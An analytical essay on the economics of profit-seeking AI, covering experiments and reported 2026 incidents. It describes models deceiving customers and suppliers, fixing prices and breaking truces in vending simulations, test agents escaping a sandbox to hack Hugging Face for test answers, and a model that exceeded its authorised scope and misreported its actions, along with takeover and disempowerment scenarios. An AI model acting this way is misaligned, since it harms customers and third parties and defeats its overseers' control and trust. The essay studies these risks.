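An owner can also train a model on whatever wins, without mentioning honesty or dishonesty. El and Zou did this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

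They then compared each model before and after training. The table gives the results for text feedback. Dishonesty means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained self | Dishonest messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
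| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Dishonesty rose in five of the six rows, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often while spreading less disinformation.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look starker than this. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent is also a relative increase, from 23 misleading pitches to 26 or 27 in tests of 1,024 products each. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is much harder to dismiss.

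Lying can't explain most of Llama's gain in sales. Only 2.6 per cent of its pitches were misleading, so even if all of those won, the honest ones must still have won 54.8 per cent of the time, assuming El and Zou's automated check caught nearly all the misleading ones. Llama mostly learned to write better pitches, with a few more falsehoods. In the elections task, the same calculation gives honest statements a win rate of only 51.8 per cent, so disinformation could in principle account for most of Llama's gain there. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better, which is a different problem for an owner.

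El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of by life story. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but disinformation in the elections task didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

They also showed real people pairs of product descriptions. The trained Llama's version won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, so the seller's advantage carried over from simulated customers to human ones. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't spend any money, and the experiment didn't test whether they would return a watch case after finding that it wasn't made of the silicone the pitch had promised.

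### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that has AI systems run small businesses, has done the most direct tests of what these systems do when told to make money. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had language models operate a simulated vending machine, partly to measure how well they could acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. Early 2025 models often made a profit, but all of them had runs in which they misread delivery schedules or forgot orders and never recovered.

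The current version starts each model with $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. The model is told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. In the competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged just over $8,000 when running a vending machine on its own, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena, where it competed with other AIs, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied it, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that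 had run short.

In a July contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, Opus 5 broke 11 price truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 started a wholesale business without anyone suggesting it, and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This is the clearest case in these tests of a model seeking power over others, because it used its control of supplies to get competitors to follow its prices.

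By September, the pattern had changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the models, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

### Whether the dishonest models earned more

The next table compares how the models reportedly behaved, sometimes in the Arena, with their average balances after a simulated year of running a business alone. The balances come from the September tests and the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.

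| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods without paying |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, broke truces, ignored refund requests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Broke two truces, paid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories |

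All six acquired at least 18 times the money they started with, but the table shows little sign that worse conduct earned more. The balances are also uncertain, by about $2,100 either way for Opus 5.

Models that behaved badly have both won and lost in the Arena. In July, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics in April, but it attributes this account to Sam Altman, who runs the company that made GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. GPT-6 Sol, which kept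 goods without paying, won three of four games in September. That record alone is weak evidence that it was the best player, since if three players were equally good, one of them would win at least three of four games a third of the time.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of honesty, because the models also differ in how well they plan and bargain. Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it was honest, or because dishonest suppliers found it easier to exploit. A better test would run one model many times with the same goal and forbid deception in half the runs. It would also show how much of the misconduct comes from the open-ended instruction, which these comparisons can't show because every model received it.

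A negotiation contest led by researchers at MIT provides broader evidence on warmth. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran well over 100,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, including how often they reached a deal. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value. Which style an owner should prefer depends on how many deals a dominant agent loses. In an invented example where every deal is worth 100, an agent that takes 60 per cent of the value but reaches a deal in only 60 per cent of negotiations earns 36 per negotiation on average, while one that takes half and reaches a deal in 80 per cent earns 40. The contest doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones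 in other ways.

### Agents that nobody told to get rich

AI agents sometimes seek resources without being told to make money. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built 24 small worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a little for each call to its model, and dropped out permanently if it ran out. Agents could earn more only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, and there were three puzzles a day. They could also message each other, transfer energy and elect a leader. Their instructions included a sentence telling them to survive but no economic strategy.

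In 12 of these worlds, agents made 86 transfers of energy, many to others that were about to run out. They also made loans, and some candidates promised puzzles in exchange for votes. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle, but after winning the election it gave all three puzzles to others, and it later admitted that it had broken its promise.

Zhang and Shang let the leader decide who got the puzzles in six worlds and used a lottery in the other six. Giving the leader this power made the agents more unequal in both model families, by 0.085 on an index that runs from 0 to 1 (p = 0.025), and leaders took many more puzzles for themselves. It also had benefits, since fewer days passed with puzzles left unassigned and the longest time any agent went without one was shorter.

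In four other worlds, Zhang and Shang removed the sentence about survival, and the agents behaved much as before. In another four, they made energy meaningless, so nobody could run out. Transfers fell from 41 to 1, but the agents kept competing for office and trading votes for puzzles. So competition for control over work didn't depend on being told to survive or on the danger of running out of energy.

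No controller gains or loses anything in these worlds. If a company owned all six agents, it would care about the total number of puzzles they solved and very little about which agents got rich. An agent that won office by trading votes might add nothing to the company's income.

### From simulations to real firms

The vending score leaves out many of the costs a real owner would face. In July, Opus 5 saved about $108 a run compared with GPT-5.6 Sol by refusing refunds. A 1 per cent chance of a $10,800 legal bill would, on average, wipe out that saving. The simulation also ends after a year, so a model that cheats a supplier in the last month loses nothing, although a real owner would still need suppliers the next year.

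El and Zou also note that real users, unlike simulated ones, can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. The die-roll task took only minutes and involved less than a dollar. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) list the link between short behavioural experiments and long-term change as an open question. Long-term change may depend on more than what each person asks for. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a society in which nobody's preferences change, but moral AI alters which kinds of people prosper and so become more common.

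Models sometimes notice that they are in a test, which could bias the results in either direction. Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation and may have treated its customers as pieces in a game. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered reading the benchmark's paper and became timid, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, placed orders too small for wholesale prices and finished 12th. Petersson argues that misconduct in a simulation is still a warning, because nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business, TechFeed reports. Only days before Andon Labs published the July results, Anthropic's audits had found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. An owner who relied on general safety tests might therefore not expect what the same model did under pressure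 to make money.

Köbis and colleagues cite misconduct by software that real firms used. Ride-sharing algorithms told to maximise profit urged drivers to move so that a shortage would push up fares, and a rent-setting program engaged in unlawful price fixing. These cases show that such behaviour also occurs outside laboratories, but not whether the firms profited overall after lawsuits and lost customers.

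The few real shops that language models have run mostly suffered from poor business decisions instead. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists just over $14,000 in total sales from seven vending machines, but no profit figure. In Project Vend, a shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs ran with a Claude model, the first phase lost money because of mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). Another Claude model ran a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal and ruined it by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The second phase of Project Vend went better, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed the model, its instructions, its tools and the staffing all at once, so it is unclear which change helped. Losses like these give an owner an ordinary commercial reason to ask for an AI that bargains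 harder, even if the owner doesn't want it to lie.

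## What holds controllers back, and whether restraint survives competition

An owner who wants an AI that bargains harder also has to consider what else it might do to make money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI given an open-ended order to maximise profit would earn its company $20 million more than a restricted one, but would have a 1 per cent chance of breaking into other firms' systems and doing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so society loses $30 million on average. The company still gains unless it has to bear enough of the cost.

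### How each constraint changes the decision

The risk of losing control deters companies even without outside enforcement, because the company itself suffers if the AI takes over its accounts. But as the calculation based on Gans's model showed, this risk does much less to deter owners who have little to lose.

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose an AI system would earn a company $20 million but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 billion in damage. A company worth $1 billion would expect to pay $10 million, half of what it gains, so it would go ahead. Only a company worth more than $2 billion would hold back. The victims also have to win in court. If they succeed less than 40 per cent of the time, even a company that could pay the full $5 billion would go ahead.

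*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that the owner of a harmful AI may be dead, abroad, hard to find or unable to pay. It adds that even a solvent owner often can't foresee what its AI will do, or watch it closely enough to stop it.

Regulation can require precautions before anything goes wrong. Suppose a break-in would cost a company everything it is worth, and monitoring that costs $5 million cuts the chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A company worth $1 billion would buy the monitoring without any rule, because its expected liability falls by $9 million. A company worth $500 million would save only $4.5 million, so it wouldn't. Compulsory monitoring therefore matters most for companies too small to pay for the harm they might do.

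Rules fail when the regulator can't see what a company is doing, when the company can move elsewhere, or when the government depends on its money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the AI industry drew $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, so depending on an industry's money doesn't always stop a government from enforcing its rules.

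Controls are also harder to apply when agents from different companies deal with each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A company that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. In a shared marketplace, a company needs the other members to agree on rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, so even a careful company may be unable to prevent a failure that its own agent helps cause.

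Customers' distrust reduces the revenue an ambitious AI can bring in, and this restrains controllers most when customers can check what they are buying. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that the first AI products to sell widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. They argue that the cost of getting AI to do a task is falling much faster than the cost of checking the result. Competition then pushes companies to deploy systems that nobody has properly checked, and other people bear much of the risk. Using a second AI to check the first may give false confidence, because both can miss the same errors.

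Distrust doesn't protect people who aren't customers. It can even put them at greater risk if buyers want a ruthless agent, as many participants did in the die-roll study by Köbis and colleagues.

A developer's own safety rules remove some options before anyone weighs the profit. But the rules don't bind competitors, and the developer can rewrite them when they become burdensome, as Anthropic did when it made its commitment to pause depend on having a lead.

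Limits on what an AI may own affect who keeps the proceeds, because the legal owner can take the money back. Delaware also requires company directors to be human. But an AI that manages somebody's bank account can often spend the money without owning it, and the owner may not notice until it is gone.

### A corporation run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues would let AI agents manage property openly, through companies with human owners. They illustrate the problem of assigning responsibility with an imagined household in 2030, where a user accepts an AI's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The AI starts 17 copies of itself and consults models made by other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of the programs used a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision or who was responsible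 for it.

They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work as follows:

1. A human registers the A-corp, and its ownership is on public record.
2. A managing AI receives a secret digital key. An action counts as the A-corp's only if it carries a signature from this key or from a pass that the key has issued.
3. The manager gives other AIs limited passes, for example to spend up to $100.
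4. Banks and suppliers check these credentials before they deal with an agent.
5. If an agent does harm, investigators follow the signatures back to the A-corp and its owner, and a court can take the A-corp's assets.

This would make it easier for victims to find the owner, one of the steps where liability fails. It would do less about owners who can't pay. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which an owner normally loses only the money invested in the A-corp. An owner who invested $10 million would face an expected loss of just $100,000 from a 1 per cent chance of a $5 billion disaster. Existing law lets courts take an owner's other assets if the company had too little capital or served as cover for fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to use this power readily. They would also consider unlimited liability if limited liability worked badly. A minimum capital requirement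 would address the problem more directly.

The A-corp is also meant to deter the AI. An AI with long-term plans needs money and computing power, so it has a reason to avoid anything that would lead a court to confiscate those resources. Arbel and colleagues thus use the AI's need for resources, usually cited as a reason to expect AIs to seek power as a means to their goals, as a way to control it. The manager would have to be careful about sharing its key, because an AI with other goals could spend everything. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and the survivors would tend to pursue consistent goals.

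This deterrent works only if the AI expects to benefit from the A-corp's assets. If the owner withdraws all the profit, the AI has little to lose. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let a successful AI spend some of the money on its own goals, much as a company pays a manager. An owner would accept this if the AI earned more than it cost, but the AI would then have its own money to spend on goals the owner doesn't share.

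They concede that some people fear an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel, but reply that the law could confiscate a rebellious A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps, which benefit from trade and order, would help stop it. This is plausible while the courts and law-abiding A-corps are stronger than the rebel. An AI that expected to defeat them would have no reason to fear losing its property.

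Voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because a criminal and a customer may both prefer an anonymous agent, and a pedestrian can't choose which AI drives the car that hits them. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require public-facing agents to register and businesses to check their credentials. Major economies could discourage companies from moving to a country with weaker rules by making registration a condition of access to their markets and computing power. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued instead for banning companies run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

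### What the Hugging Face break-in cost OpenAI

Events in 2026 offer some evidence of how these constraints burden a developer. In July, OpenAI was testing two models in what it thought was an isolated environment. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had left off the usual safeguards because it expected the models to stay inside. According to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, Hugging Face found that the intrusion was aimed at getting the answers to a cybersecurity test and had reached five customer datasets.

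Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Delangue made this demand instead of suing.

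A public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face hack, according to Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group says it had to divert resources to explaining the break-in to regulators and the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. It accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports. But it wants a court order and its legal fees, not damages, according to the Italian outlet Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

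California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November and called the break-in "entirely foreseeable". The state wants $2,500 for each violation, along with better monitoring and secure testing (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If a court counted each of the 80 known incidents Bonta refers to as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. Reaching the $100 million that Delangue had asked for would take 40,000 violations. A court could count many violations within one incident, so the penalty could be much larger. Even so, the testing changes the state wants may cost OpenAI more than the fine.

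Liability also depends on what investigators can find out. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents. SGGP reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of them public. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that every major laboratory faced it. A developer has less reason to report incidents if each report can add to its fine.

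### The pauses and what changed

In September, a research model in training got limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. Late that month, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most advanced models. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks later.

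OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what it had done. These faults are dangerous, but they also make the model harder to sell, since few businesses want to give an agent access to their accounts if it ignores limits and misreports its work.

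On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until the following year. It doesn't say why OpenAI postponed the listing, so we can't attribute the delay to the incidents. It also doesn't estimate how much the pauses cost.

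Gan's race model gives a rough estimate of what such a delay might cost. In the model, a week's delay reduces a laboratory's expected payoff by about 0.6 per cent, which would be $7.5 billion for OpenAI if its valuation measured that payoff. The real loss could be far smaller, since OpenAI didn't stop all its work and Gan chose the model's parameters for a laboratory in a close race. But even a tenth of $7.5 billion would be more than Delangue asked for.

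The pauses did change how OpenAI trains its models. Its most advanced models now train without access to the live internet and use stored copies of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI says this will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't said what those safeguards would be. It also set AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Business Standard reports that they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had some outside connection. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several more, Singh reports, and OpenAI notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

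*OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), on the Russian-language site InfoCity, reports that OpenAI rates the new model "critical" for cybersecurity risk, and that it is the company's first public model to be rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The release alone doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed what was wrong with the earlier model or accepted more risk because its rival Anthropic was days away from a stock market listing.

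The incidents are weaker evidence of what would happen if a company wanted its AI to seek power. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to break into Hugging Face, and the company had no use for stolen test answers, so it had every reason to stop them. If an AI made its owner rich by breaking rules, the owner would have profits to offset the legal costs and a reason to hide what the AI was doing. Employees might also be less alarmed by an obedient AI, because the company would still control it. But a court would probably treat an owner who ordered a break-in much more harshly than one who failed to prevent it.

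### How the unrestrained could come to own most resources

Even if most controllers hold back, those who don't may grow faster. Dan Hendrycks bases *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* on this process. Natural selection needs variation, a way for traits to persist, and traits that affect how fast their carriers spread. AI systems differ from each other, developers copy and build on successful ones, and a system that gains more money or users tends to spread. If ruthless systems gain more, they can become common even if few people set out to build them.

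In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to companies and governments. They expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that give AI more authority. About 60 per cent of national income in the United States goes to workers. If AI replaces most of them, much of this money will go to the owners of AI instead, and ordinary people will lose influence as workers and consumers. This could happen without any AI planning to take power.

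A difference in growth rates matters far more than a small starting share. Suppose a group of ambitious owners holds 1 per cent of all wealth. If the group's wealth grows at a steady 10 per cent a year and everyone else's at 3 per cent, the two are equal when 0.01 × 1.10ᵗ = 0.99 × 1.03ᵗ, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.03), or about 70 years. The table shows how this time changes with the group's growth rate and starting share.

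| Group's yearly growth | Years to draw level from 1% of wealth | Years from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 476 | 953 |
| 10% | 70 | 140 |
| 50% | 12 | 25 |

A group that starts with a hundredth as much wealth needs only about twice as long. But at 4 per cent the process takes centuries, and it is hard to believe that anyone would keep such a small advantage for that long.

The people who fall behind may still become richer. After 70 years of 3 per cent growth, everyone else has about eight times their original wealth, even though their share has fallen to half. Somebody with satiable preferences might not mind. But by then the ambitious group could outbid them for land and political influence, which could threaten what they have.

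Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that competition selects firms that make profits and eliminates those that make losses, whatever their managers intended. Some survivors are simply lucky. Reckless AI owners could therefore succeed as a group even though any one of them could fail.

Suppose the ambitious 1 per cent consists of 100 equally rich owners whose wealth grows at 50 per cent a year, but each has a 5 per cent chance every year of losing everything. After 14 years, about half of them are ruined, yet the group can expect to own roughly as much as everyone else combined. The risk delays the group from reaching that point by only two years. If the ruined owners lost their wealth to their own AIs, power-seekers, whether human or AI, would hold even more of the world's resources. Only failures that also hurt other people, or scare the remaining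 owners into stopping, would change this result much.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley reached a more reassuring result in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). In their basic case, investors can insure against every risk, and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. An investor's long-run survival depends on

ln β − D,

where β is how much the investor values next year relative to this one, and D measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. Anyone with a lower value than somebody else eventually loses nearly all their share.

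For example, suppose the economy depends on repeated tosses of a fair coin. One investor has a β of 0.97 but thinks heads comes up 60 per cent of the time, which makes D about 0.02 and the total −0.051. Another has a β of 0.96 and correct beliefs, for a total of −0.041. The second investor wins in the long run despite being less patient. The formula includes neither greed nor willingness to take risks, so a restrained owner with an accurate AI could do very well.

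But everyone in this model trades by the same rules, and nobody can steal, deceive customers or pay for a change in the law. The result also weakens when investors can't insure against every risk, because people with less accurate beliefs then sometimes survive. So ordinary market competition rewards patience and accuracy, and it rewards ruthlessness only to the extent that ruthless owners can earn more than others and keep what they earn.

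### Property, taxes and coalitions

Secure property rights limit what ruthless owners can gain. If the group's 10 per cent growth depended on taking things from others, reliable courts might reduce it to the 4 per cent in the table. Other people can also buy shares in the fast-growing companies, which narrows the gap in wealth. But the companies would still have as much power, and their new shareholders would have a reason to oppose restrictions on the companies.

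A tax can stop the process. Suppose the ambitious owners are 1 per cent of the population, and every year the government taxes all wealth at the same rate and divides the money equally among everyone. If the group's wealth grows at 10 per cent a year before tax and everyone else's at 3 per cent, a tax of just over 3 per cent keeps the group below half of all wealth for good. With a 5 per cent tax, its share levels off at about 24 per cent. If the group's wealth grows at 50 per cent instead, the tax must be about 16 per cent to keep its share below half. These figures assume that the tax doesn't slow growth and that nobody avoids it.

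Arbel and colleagues also rely on taxation to prevent A-corps from leaving people powerless. They add that voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful that governments would keep serving voters. Like Carvalho and Hadshar, they think citizens lose influence once nobody needs their work, while rich companies gain influence over laws and public opinion. A tax may therefore be easy to introduce while the group owns 2 per cent of everything but impossible once it owns 40 per cent.

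A coalition to stop the group faces a similar deadline. At first, everyone else has 99 times the group's wealth and could easily stop it by denying it chips, customers or legal protection. If the group's wealth grows by 50 per cent a year, it has 6 per cent of all wealth after five years and 30 per cent after ten. If it grows by 10 per cent a year, the group has only 2 per cent after ten years, which leaves the coalition much more time to organise. Each member would also prefer to leave the confrontation to the others, and may profit from trading with the group in the meantime.

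### Whether careful owners can grow just as fast

Careful owners might not need to stop the group if they could copy its strategy. Paul Christiano examined this possibility in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). The name comes from proofs about symmetric games, in which a player can adopt any winning strategy available to the opponent. Suppose AI systems with bad goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people with well-aligned AI control the other 99. If the bad systems find an effective way to gain influence, the people can tell their own AIs to use it too. The people should then be able to keep about 99 per cent of the influence in the long run.

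In the growth example, the careful owners would also grow at 10 per cent, and the group would stay at 1 per cent for ever. Small disadvantages wouldn't matter much. If safety precautions reduced the careful owners' growth to 9 per cent, the group would need about 500 years to catch up. If the careful owners grew at 10 per cent but spent 4 per cent of their wealth each year on living well, it would take 113 years.

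Under this defence, careful owners can keep up only if their AIs gather wealth as effectively as those of ruthless owners, so they too have an instrumental incentive to build power-seeking AI. They can still hold back by insisting that it obeys them and respects the law. But Christiano's assumption gives no reason to think that an owner who refuses to build a wealth-seeking AI at all could keep up.

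Christiano himself discussed ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that well-aligned AI may be much harder to build than AI that is merely capable. If developers can't tell whether an AI is loyal, careful owners have to restrict it or do without it, while reckless ones let it act freely. It is also easier to train an AI to increase a bank balance than to serve everything a person cares about.

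Some strategies are useless to people who care about the consequences. A group that doesn't mind a devastated planet can threaten to release a pandemic, but people who would hate to carry out that threat can't gain much by making it. Humans also need food, clean air and a tolerable climate, whereas an AI may need only electricity and working machines. Humans therefore have to spend resources on protecting themselves that an AI could spend on growing.

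Copying also takes time. If the first owner to develop some weapon or technology can use it to disarm everyone else, learning the method a year later won't help the others. And the careful 99 per cent consists of companies and governments that compete with each other, and some of them may join the ambitious group if it offers them a share.
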